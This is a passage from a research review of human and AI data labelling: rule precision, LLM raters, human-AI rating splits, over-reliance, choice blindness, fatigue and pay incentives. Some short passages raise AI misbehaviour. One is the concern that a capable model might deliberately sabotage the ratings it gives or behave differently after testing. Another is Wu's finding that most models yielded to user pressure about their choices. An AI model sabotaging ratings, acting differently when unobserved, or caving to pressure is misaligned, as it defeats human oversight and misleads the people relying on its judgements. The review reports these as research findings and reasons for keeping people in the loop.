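| Rule with 80% precision on 160, people on 40 | 40 | 158 | 91.8% |
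| Rule with 70% precision on 160, people on 40 | 40 | 142 | 90.2% |
| Rule with 80% precision on 160, five people vote on each of the 40 | 200 | 164 | 92.4% |
| Rule with 70% precision on 160, five people vote on each of the 40 | 200 | 148 | 90.8% |

The rule improves the dataset if it is more accurate than people on the items it covers, so the break-even precision here is 75%. The last two rows show the effect of using the saved labels for majority votes, assuming that the voters make unrelated mistakes. The votes add to the gain from the better rule but do not fully offset the loss from the worse one.

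People's accuracy may also differ between the two sets of items. Rules tend to cover the obvious cases, which people find easy too. If people would label 80% of the 160 items correctly and only 55% of the other 40, their average would still be 75%, but the rule with 80% precision would save labour without improving accuracy.

The developer also has to measure the rule's precision. If it is near 75%, estimating it to within five points takes about 300 reliable labels, more than the 160 items the rule applies to in a pool of 1,000. Labelling that whole pool by hand would be easier. In a pool of 100,000 with the same pattern, the rule would apply to 16,000 items, and the 300 checks would be a small fraction of that number.

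Ordinary labels are not accurate enough for this check. Suppose the checkers are right only 75% of the time on a yes/no question, and their mistakes are unrelated to the rule's. They would agree with a rule of 80% precision on 65% of items and with a rule of 70% precision on 60%, so telling the two rules apart would take about 1,500 checks.

### One wrong decision, many wrong labels

Human mistakes on the 160 items would probably be scattered across many kinds of text, while the rule's mistakes follow a pattern. A rule that labels every text containing "kill" as violent will also mislabel questions about killing weeds or stopping a computer program. At 70% precision, the rule makes 48 mistakes on the 160 items, and they could all be of this kind. The dataset would still be 90.2% right, but it would label every question about killing weeds as violent, and a model trained on it could learn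 to do the same.

Applying a rule again gives the same wrong labels, so repetition can't average out the mistakes as adding independent labellers can. Adding more rules may not help either. When Lam and colleagues increased the number of rules of each kind from 20 to 40 on a dataset of user requests, coverage rose to 99.7% but label quality fell. They suggest that redundant or poor rules agreed and produced a false consensus. On the same dataset, a method for combining votes that assumes rules err independently gave worse labels than a plain majority vote.

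A random check of the whole dataset can miss such errors. With 483 concepts and about ten marks per text, checking 1,000 texts would give only about 20 examples of a typical concept, which is too few to tell 80% precision from 70%. Rare concepts would have even fewer, so the developer has to check each important rule or concept separately. A mistake is easy to fix once someone finds it, because correcting the rule corrects every label that came from it.

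### Models that apply their own definition

When a language model labels text for a concept, what it learned about that concept in training can conflict with the developer's definition. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of "you are awful at this". It may count as toxic in an online game, where it insults another player, but not under a hate-speech policy, because it doesn't target a protected group.

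*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) reports tests of nine models on five datasets about toxic or hateful text, each with its own definition. Given only the name of the concept, such as "toxic", the models averaged 80.3% accuracy. Adding the dataset's definition raised this to only 82.0%. Overall, adding instructions or examples corrected 34.8% of the models' initial mistakes.

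Better prompts fixed about half of a model's mistakes when its stated confidence was between 60% and 70%, but about a fifth when it was above 90%. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so newer ones may follow definitions more closely.

Casanova and colleagues asked each model what makes a text toxic and compared its explanation with the dataset's definition, to measure how close the model's concept was to the developer's. Models whose explanations were closer tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. The check needs no labelled data, so a developer could use it to choose between models before labelling starts. But a correlation of that size leaves many exceptions, and it does not prove that a mismatch in concepts causes the errors.

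When given a definition from another dataset, the models changed how many texts they flagged. Two narrow definitions of hate speech led them to flag 7 to 12 percentage points too few texts, and the two broadest definitions of toxicity led them to flag 9 to 13 points too many. Their average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% and was highest with one of the narrow definitions, so a confidence threshold would not have revealed that they were using the wrong definition.

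Instructions can cause new mistakes as well as correct old ones in a model that follows them easily. When given a hate-speech definition from a Twitter dataset, Mistral-Small corrected 73.7% of its initial mistakes but changed 21.0% of its correct labels to wrong ones. Because its initial accuracy was 78%, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

One borrowed definition gave slightly higher average accuracy than the datasets' own definitions, at 82.6% compared with 82.0%. Casanova and colleagues suggest that a dataset's labellers may not have followed its written definition closely, so a different wording can fit their labels better. On comments from Fox News, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on which definition the models received, while the choice of model changed accuracy by only about 5% on average. Testing several wordings against a sample of human labels may therefore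 help more than switching models.

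## Experiments that divide rating between people and a model

In most of the benchmark tests, researchers used the gold label wherever a person would have rated an item. Real raters make mistakes, and seeing a model's work can change their answers. Several teams have therefore paid people to rate the items that are hard for a model, or to check a model's suggested labels.

### The Google DeepMind study

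Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked raters whether 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024 were factually accurate. Three people trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained whether each claim was accurate and gave a verdict. Its confidence came from repeated runs and ranged from 50% to 100%.

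The human raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid online studies. The researchers chose them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. In the first wave, 475 people rated the sentences without help from the model, and each sentence got 5.5 ratings on average. The table shows how often each rating method matched the gold labels.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
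|---|---|
| Single human raters | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of human raters | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with a human majority vote on its 280 least confident sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the model's search results and evidence | 91.3% |

The 280 sentences were those the AI rater labelled with a confidence of 0.62 or less. The human majority was right on 71.3% of them and the AI rater on 60.5%, a difference of about 30 sentences, which accounts for the whole rise in accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. On the other 1,638 sentences the AI rater was right about 92% of the time and the human majority about 82%, so sending those to people would have lowered the dataset's accuracy.

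### What the majority vote added

If five raters are each right 75.1% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the voting formula gives their majority an accuracy of 89.8%. That would have beaten the AI rater on the whole dataset, leaving less reason to divide the work. The actual majority vote was 80.6% accurate, a gain of 5.5 points over a single rater instead of about 15.

The most likely reason is that raters tended to get the same sentences wrong. If they were right 88% of the time on three quarters of the sentences and 35% of the time on the rest, their average accuracy would be about 75%, and a majority vote of five raters would reach only about 80%. People who check the same claim with the same search engine may well find the same misleading page.

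The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the paper's appendix puts the same majority vote at 84.7%. At that figure, voting produced about two thirds of the gain expected from independent raters. Both figures are well below 90%, which suggests that the raters made some of the same errors.

### Ten ways of showing the model's work

In the second wave, the researchers tested whether the AI rater could help people with the sentences that were hard for it. They split raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, one saw the model's search results, and one saw those results with the quotations the model had picked as evidence. Six groups saw different combinations of the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw a "debate" made up of two full write-ups supporting opposite verdicts. All the groups that got help also saw warnings that the material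 could be misleading.

On the 280 low-confidence sentences, single raters without help were right 67.3% of the time. Search results with evidence raised this to 73.3%, and no other form of help produced a statistically significant gain. The table separates the sentences the model rated correctly from those it rated incorrectly. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
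|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the model's verdict and reasoning often adopted the verdict. This helped a great deal when the model was right, but when it was wrong, many raters gave an answer that they would have avoided on their own, which researchers call over-reliance. The model was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the losses cancelled most of the gains. Quotations from web pages probably did no harm because they save raters some searching but leave the conclusion to them.

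Showing raters only the model's verdict lowered their accuracy on the sentences the model got wrong, but by too little to rule out chance. Adding either the reasoning or the confidence score produced a clear drop. Raters should have taken the scores as a warning, since none was above 62% on these sentences. The debate had no clear effect on accuracy. It put about twice as much text on the screen as any other display, and raters may have ignored it.

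This way of measuring over-reliance is imperfect because the model can give a wrong verdict but still supply good quotations. Some raters may have done well on those sentences because the model had found the right sources, even though it had misread them.

The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict still did worse than unaided raters where the model was wrong. Raters also took longer over each sentence with every form of help than without it.

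### Practised raters

The second wave produced too few ratings per sentence for a majority vote, so Jain and colleagues repeated the condition with search results and evidence and opened it to all previous participants. Single raters were now right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences and their majority on 84.5%, which brings the figure for the whole dataset to 91.3%. Some raters had practised the task in earlier waves, so the rise from 89.3% combines the effects of evidence and practice.

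In the third wave, raters from the same pool judged all 1,918 sentences, with about 470 people in each of four conditions. With practice, single raters working unaided were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 hard sentences they were right 74.1% of the time, almost as often as the raters who had seen evidence in the previous run.

| What practised raters saw | Accuracy of the whole dataset when people labelled the 280 |
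|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a measurable difference. The fullest display lowered single raters' accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A verdict that is right 60.5% of the time can help a rater who is right 74% of the time less than it can help a rater who is right 67% of the time, and it can mislead both. A display that helps new raters may need to change or be removed as they gain experience.

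### How far the result can be trusted

Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold because it was among the best on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to overstate the gain. This is less of a concern because a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI rater alone, and the third wave repeated the gain at 0.62 with new ratings. But the sentences and the model's confidence scores were the same each time, so only a new set of sentences could show how well the threshold carries over.

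The gold labels came from people, who may make the same mistakes as the crowd. On the 280 hard sentences, the human majority led the AI rater by about 30. If the gold label and the crowd were both wrong on 15 of the 280 and the AI rater was right, correcting those labels would take 15 correct answers from the crowd and give 15 to the model, erasing the lead. That is an error rate of only about 5% on the sentences where errors are most likely. The researchers reviewed some of the gold labels by hand and found them very accurate, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

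### Attempts on other tasks

Experiments on other tasks have not reproduced the gain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a project that Jain led, used questions about specialist knowledge, long documents, factual searches and deception by AI. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and more than 420 people from Prolific answered the same questions.

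People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the items, so no division of the work could improve on the model's accuracy by more than that. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which items those were. On three datasets about deception, it was no better than chance at ranking the model's right answers above its wrong ones. Dividing the work by confidence raised accuracy by 0.4 points, or about four of the 952 test items. The researchers calculated that a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

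For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Raters had to spot unsafe plans by AI agents, lies told by models, biased treatment of groups and factual errors. Three people judged each item, and the most common answer counted as the human answer.

People were right and Anthropic's Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. A perfect division of the work would therefore have scored more than 12 points above Sonnet alone. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, rescaling method and human–model pairing. For each one they used the division rule that did best on the test data, which favours the method. Dividing the work still scored 0.3 points lower, on average, than using only people or only the model, whichever was better.

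| Study | People | Model | Work divided by confidence | Perfect division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% | – |
| Xu and colleagues (GPT-5-mini) | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | about 78% |
| Shi and colleagues (Sonnet) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 0.3 points below the better source, on average | 78.0% |

The confidence scores help explain these results, but the gap between people and the model does not, since it was smallest in the study where dividing the work failed. In the DeepMind study, the AI rater's accuracy fell sharply as its confidence fell, while people's accuracy fell less. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in 73% of random pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The figure for agreement among the human raters was only 64%. With signals this weak, a rule that hands items to people replaces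 about as many right answers as wrong ones.

Earlier work also suggests that gains are uncommon when the model is stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

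### Help that makes people repeat the model's mistakes

Both 2026 projects also tested ways of helping raters, and raters again relied too much on the model. Xu and colleagues showed raters the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the items where it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on items the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points on items the model had got wrong, an increase too small to rule out chance. Raters also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

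Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing three candidate answers in random order and hiding the model's confidence, but it did not work well. When the model's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a dataset about lies and 16% on one about emotional conversations.

With three suggested answers, the overall accuracy of the human majority fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong, which are the only ones where a person can improve on the model's label, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On detailed plans by AI agents that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. Shi and colleagues caution that these are comparisons between conditions rather than a controlled test of the effect of help.

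In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the model split each item into smaller questions and gave people the ones it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long documents but did not improve it on deception. When a conversation was about gardening, for example, the model produced questions about gardening advice and none about whether the AI in the conversation was being deceptive.

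### Checking a suggested label

Many labelling projects use a simpler method, mainly to save time. A model suggests a label for every item, and a person accepts or corrects it.

The largest time saving was in *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025). People sorting tweets by propaganda technique took 151.7 seconds per tweet unaided and 41.1 seconds when they saw passages that a Llama model had already marked and labelled. They also agreed with one another more often when they had the model's suggestions. Part of the time saving may come from an easier task, because unaided raters chose a broad category and then one of 14 techniques, while those with suggestions judged only the label for the whole tweet.

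Other tests found smaller savings. *AnnoABSA* (2026) tested a tool for labelling opinions in texts and found that suggestions cut the time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people labelling the emotions in short texts took about a third less time when they could see and check the model's labels.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found that GPT-4's suggestions did not save raters time. They asked 410 people to mark themes, such as reasons for getting vaccinated, in quotations from community conversations. On the main dataset, raters took 54 seconds per quotation unaided and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions. Those with suggestions also had to say how useful the suggestions were, which may account for some of the difference. Reading a suggestion also takes time, and the suggestion saves little time when the rater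 still has to read the whole quotation.

The same experiment measured how much suggestions shifted people towards the model's labels. Five people judged each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. The crowd chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 picked without suggestions and between 81% and 87% with them, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

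This pull distorts any test that uses the checked labels as gold labels. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against the unaided crowd and 0.79 when scored against people who had seen its suggestions, although its labels were the same. The suggestions also changed the dataset's content. The unaided crowd found four quotations in which people based vaccine decisions on data, and the crowd with suggestions found 19. An analyst would have drawn a different conclusion about the community from each set.

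Agreement between raters does not reveal whether they are being swayed by a model's suggestions, because raters who follow the same suggestion agree with each other. In Schroeder and colleagues' test, the share of GPT-4's themes that all five raters chose rose from 8% to 38% when the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) offers some evidence that the influence can be weak. Raters labelling hateful posts had a kappa of 0.59 with hints from a model and 0.57 on a fresh set of 500 posts without them, and a strong influence would probably have raised agreement more. But the two sets contained different posts, and nobody measured how often raters followed the hints.

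*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with definite answers, unlike questions of theme or emotion, where nobody can be sure whether the suggestion or the unaided crowd was right. The researchers gave 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure presented as an AI's. They had written the figures themselves and deliberately made some of them wrong.

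People caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught just 31% of violations of the rules for what counts as a valid figure, which they could notice only if they understood those rules. A safety label that misapplies a policy is more like a rule violation than a typing error, so a quick check may miss it.

Raters who distrusted AI caught more mistakes and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes a week before the task but could not assign them, so other differences between the raters may partly explain the results. Showing three correct or three wrong suggestions at the start had no lasting effect, and neither did a bonus for the most accurate raters. When raters had to type in the right figure after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions,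 including fewer correct ones. Accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it.

These results support having people label at least the test items before they see the model's suggestions. Asking people to check the model's labels makes more sense for training data, provided that the model's errors are easy to see.

### Whether human raters stay useful

As models improve, people can correct them on fewer items, and machine labels are already good enough for some training data. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained filters to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Filters trained on about 25,000 labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than those trained on 3,800 human labels. The machine labels cost $28 and the human ones $316.

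Each filter's score in that project still came from a test set that several people had labelled, and an independent expert agreed with their majority on 88.3% of a sample. The good result also depended on asking GPT-5.2 the two questions that the researchers had written for people, after a pilot with a single question had produced low agreement. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that "humans remain essential as evaluators".

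Jain and colleagues give three reasons for keeping people involved even if AI raters become better overall. People and models have different weaknesses, so they are harder for a model in training to exploit together. Human values change, and only people can say what they want in a new situation. And a capable model might deliberately sabotage the ratings it gives, so relying on AI raters alone is risky.

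When Jain and colleagues presented the work on LessWrong, an online forum, a commenter disputed the argument from values. The commenter argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so a good enough AI could predict its verdict accurately and the committee would not need to meet. The commenter also argued that people are inconsistent and their answers can depend on what they happen to have read, so trying to make them more accurate may be doomed. The commenter wanted AI to learn an idea of human values that holds up despite these inconsistencies, and added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one.

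Sophie Bridgers, one of the study's two lead authors, replied that people would have to check whether the predictions were accurate. She accepted that human input could shrink if the AI passed this check, but said some checking would have to continue because values change over time and a model might behave well during testing and differently afterwards. Neither side thinks today's quick preference judgements are enough. They disagree about whether human judgement will remain a regular source of labels or become an occasional test of the AI's predictions.

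Jain and others have since left Google DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit that works on combining human and AI judgement. Its announcement, *Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment*, reports an $11 million grant and predicts that for many years people will have strengths that AI lacks. The founders accept that most researchers in the field now use models in place of human judges, partly because models are cheaper and partly because many expect people to matter less. One commenter noted that reasonable people would disagree about the right verdict on topics like cultural bias or dependence on AI companions, which makes it hard to show that any judge is improving.

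Shi and colleagues' comparison of second opinions provides the most direct evidence for the founders' view. People's mistakes correlated with a model's at 0.41, while Sonnet's correlated with those of Google's Gemini at 0.60. Always choosing the better of a person's answer and a model's would have been right 78–79% of the time, compared with 75% for the better of the two models' answers. People therefore added information that a second model did not, but nobody has found a reliable way to tell when to use it.

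To leave room for improvement, the researchers kept only tasks on which their screening model was right less than 70% of the time. In an ordinary labelling job, a person could probably correct a leading model on fewer items. Jain and colleagues also warn that the value of human raters will become harder to measure as models improve. An experiment of this kind needs gold labels from someone more reliable than both the raters and the model, and on some subjects, such as moral questions, there may already be no such person.

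## Experiments and surveys on labellers' mistakes, pay and working conditions

Sharing labelling between people and models makes sense only if the people answer consistently, take care and do the work themselves. Researchers have tested all three, and have also asked data workers about their working conditions.

### Choices that labellers don't remember

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when somebody changes their preference label. Fifty people from Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. For each person, ten of these choices led to a screen that showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of these screens, the answer was the one the person had rejected.

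People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%. Thirty-nine of the 50 people never objected. One person had picked an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer. The next screen showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the person praised it for being specific and accurate.

Psychologists use the term choice blindness for people's failure to notice that their choice has been swapped for an option they rejected. In the original experiment, published in 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, and people missed 87% of the swaps.

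The reasons people wrote give a more mixed picture than the 91%:

| What the written reason was based on | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| The person objected to the swap | 18 |
| The answer they had really chosen | 69 |
| The answer on the screen, which they had rejected | 42 |
| Neither, only vague praise such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 |

Only the 42 in the third row clearly made up reasons for a choice they had not made. The 69 who described their real choice remembered something about it, and may not have read the new screen closely. In a later questionnaire, nine people described the swapping although they had never objected to it. AI models sorted the reasons into these groups, and Wu reports a manual check of the results.

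The experiment shows that many labellers remember their choices poorly and will defend the opposite choice, so asking them to confirm or explain a stored label is a poor way to find mistakes. The 91% doesn't measure how often preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after the person had chosen, and an ordinary labelling project would have stored the original choice.

Many of the choices seem to have been close, which would leave participants with little preference to remember. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on 56.1% of pairs, where coin flips would give 50%. Two labellers who each picked the better answer about two thirds of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree about that often.

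The screen in Wu's experiment also hid the second answer, while many professional tools keep both in view, which should make a swap easier to spot. Professional labellers may also differ from the 50 online workers. Wu's other experiment with people's preferences trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, so it measures the harm wrong labels do and not how often people give them.

Wu gave a similar test to 15 AI models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. After each model had compared two answers and explained its choice, Wu told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, probably because they could read their own explanation in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 1.5% of the time when it had explained its choice, but 51.7% of the time when it had given only the choice. Models gave way more often to social pressure. When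 a user said that the other answer was much better and asked for a second look, the typical model gave way about nine times in ten.

### Consistency, fatigue and strain

A more direct way to test consistency is to give people the same item twice without telling them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) did this with two people who labelled writing from research papers, partly for whether it was annoying. One person kept the same label on 61 of 80 hidden repeats and the other on 67. On a yes/no question, a labeller with a 14% chance of departing from their usual answer each time would be about as consistent as the first person.

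One of the two changed labels to and from "annoying" almost equally often, so the changes would mostly cancel in an average. The other called 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in a second batch labelled on a different day, though the rate stayed flat within each batch. A developer who had one model's answers labelled on Monday and another's on Thursday could mistake a shift like this for a difference between the models. Mixing the two models' answers in random order prevents this.

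Fatigue within a single session seems to affect few people when the task is short and easy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) reanalyses records of 2,571 online workers who each sorted 200 small pictures into ten classes. Average accuracy was 94.9%. Only 18 workers did more than ten percentage points worse on the second hundred pictures than on the first, though chance alone would produce only one or two such drops among this many workers with 95% accuracy. Even if all 18 had lost 50 points, average accuracy in the second half would have fallen by less than half a point.

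Quality checks can miss these lapses. Nine of the 18 passed the project's attention checks, which were ten easy test questions spread through the session. One worker passed nine of the ten even though their accuracy fell to about 15% for roughly 20 pictures before it recovered. Other workers labelled the same pictures correctly, so harder pictures don't explain the drops.

Harder work may be more tiring. Mou and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks the accuracy of each person's recent answers and sends them fewer items when it falls. It beat systems that assume a person's accuracy is constant, but the people in those tests were simulated. In real use, somebody would have to check enough of each person's answers to measure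 their recent accuracy.

In labelling projects that last weeks, fatigue is hard to separate from other changes. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, measured by a form of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. As the project went on, two of the three also gave the same label several times in a row more often, which may mean that they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

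Speed did not explain the fall. The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine, but agreement held steady during the largest speed-up and dropped most sharply after their pace had levelled off. Longer tweets had about the same agreement as short ones. The best predictor was the time between the first and last label on a tweet:

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Agreement (kappa) |
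|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues link the wider gaps to coursework deadlines, which fell during the later batches. Another explanation is that the early agreement was too high. The software hid each student's labels from the others, but the three students labelled the same 901 tweets within a minute of one another, so they may well have been sitting together and could have talked. If so, agreement would have fallen partly because they began working independently.

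Labellers' mistakes cancel out only if they point in different directions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could push many labellers the same way, for example towards answers that offer immediate comfort. If 20% of labels come from stressed people, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the comforting answer, the share of labels favouring that answer rises by 3 percentage points. Collecting ten times as many labels would not reduce that shift.

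These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit but haven't measured any effect, and they point out that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not preference labelling.

### What a labeller earns by taking care

Careful labelling takes longer, and the pay rule determines who pays for the extra time. Suppose a developer pays $6 for a batch of 60 yes/no items. A careful labeller takes an hour per batch and is right 90% of the time, while a hasty one finishes three batches an hour and is right 60% of the time.

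| Pay rule for each batch | Careful, per hour | Hasty, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $6 for every batch | $6.00 | $18.00 |
| $6 for every batch, plus $3 if at least 8 of 10 hidden test items are right | $8.79 | $19.51 |
| $6 only if at least 4 of 5 hidden test items are right | $5.51 | $6.07 |
| $6 only if at least 8 of 10 hidden test items are right | $5.58 | $3.01 |

Under plain pay per item, a hasty labeller earns three times as much as a careful one. A $3 bonus barely changes this, and the bonus would have to exceed $28 for the careful labeller to earn more. Rejecting bad batches works better because the hasty labeller risks losing the whole $6. But with five test items, hasty work still passes about a third of the time, and at three attempts an hour it pays slightly more than careful work. With ten test items, careful work pays more.

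Under the strictest rule, careful labellers have about one batch in 14 rejected through bad luck, and lose an hour's pay each time. The test items also have to look like the others, or hasty labellers can take care with those alone.

If each person may do only one batch, a hasty labeller gains 40 free minutes but no extra pay. If they value their time at $6 an hour, a bonus of a little over $5 is enough to make careful work worthwhile. Most pay experiments are closer to this case, since each person does a task once.

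### Experiments on pay and quality

Mason and Watts found in 2009 that higher pay led online workers to complete more tasks but not to do each one better. This is the result to expect from the first row of the table, since paying more per batch makes it worth doing more batches but still doesn't reward care.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found a more complicated pattern on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Whoever posts a job there can reject a worker's submission, which leaves the worker unpaid and lowers their approval rating, which affects what other jobs they can get.

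In one experiment, researchers asked 1,000 people to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling mistakes for 50 cents. After people accepted the job, the researchers promised some of them an extra dollar regardless of how they did, and others an extra dollar if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Both offers led people to find 1.3 more mistakes on average than people who were offered no bonus. The conditional bonus cost less because not everybody earned it.

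Ho and colleagues also told half of the people in each group that they would be paid if they found just one mistake. Among those with no bonus, people given this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes. Ho and colleagues infer that ordinary pay on MTurk already works like pay for performance, because workers fear rejection and don't know how much work is enough. This would explain why paying everyone more improved the work, since workers had more to lose. They suggest that extra pay had less room to improve the work in earlier studies, such as Mason and Watts's, because the task was easy or the instructions made the standard clear.

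Bonuses improved work on only some of the four tasks tested, those where people who spent longer also did better. Proofreading is one example, since a second reading finds more mistakes. A labeller who has misunderstood a safety policy may not do better by rereading the text, and a person choosing between two nearly equal answers may have no better answer to find. Clearer instructions are more likely than bonuses to help with such labels.

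Another approach is to set pay so that labellers skip questions when they are unsure. In *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014), labellers can skip any question, and their pay depends on a few hidden test questions. Each right answer to a test question multiplies the pay by 1/T, where T is the confidence below which the developer would rather have no answer. A skip leaves the pay unchanged, and a wrong answer cuts it to the minimum.

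With a confidence threshold T of 0.8, three test questions, a top payment of $1 and a minimum of zero, three right answers earn $1. Two right answers and a skip earn 80 cents, three skips earn 51 cents, and any wrong answer reduces the payment to zero. A right answer pays 1.25 times as much as a skip, so a labeller who is 90% sure earns more on average by answering (0.9 × 1.25 is more than 1), while one who is 70% sure earns more by skipping (0.7 × 1.25 is less than 1). The payment therefore rewards people for following Chow's rule, under which a machine abstains when its confidence is below a threshold.

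Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only rule that rewards honest skipping and pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted test answers are all wrong. In MTurk trials with more than 900 worker-task pairs, error rates fell significantly for the same money or less. Some of that fall is expected when people skip questions they would otherwise have guessed.

The rule is harsh when there are many test questions. A labeller who answers everything and is right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of making no mistakes on ten test questions, and a single mistake cuts their pay to the minimum. Shah and Zhou say the rule also needs questions with a known right answer. That rules out most preference labels.

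### Paying for honest answers without gold labels

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for questions whose answers nobody can check. The rules pay each labeller based on how their answers relate to other labellers' answers. Paying for agreement alone doesn't work, because labellers who call every text "safe" agree perfectly and earn the most for no effort.

In theory, the original peer prediction method makes honesty the best choice for any labeller who expects the others to be honest. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, explain that its main weakness is that everyone giving the same fixed answer can also be stable, and honesty typically isn't the best-paid stable outcome. They show how to adjust the payments so that honesty pays more than any other stable outcome when there are two possible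 answers. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, add that the original method requires the developer to know in advance how labellers' answers are likely to be distributed.

Newer methods compare answers across many items. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) describes them as paying for the information that one person's labels carry about another's. A simple version counts how often two labellers match on the same text and subtracts how often they match on unrelated texts. Suppose 20% of the texts are unsafe, and honest, careful labellers are right on 90% of them:

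| What the two labellers do | Match on the same text | Match on unrelated texts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest and careful | 82% | 62% | 20 |
| One is careful, the other hasty (60% right) | 58% | 53% | 5 |
| Both always answer "safe" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both are careful but swap "safe" and "unsafe" | 82% | 62% | 20 |
| Both copy the same language model, which is 90% right | 100% | 62% | 38 |

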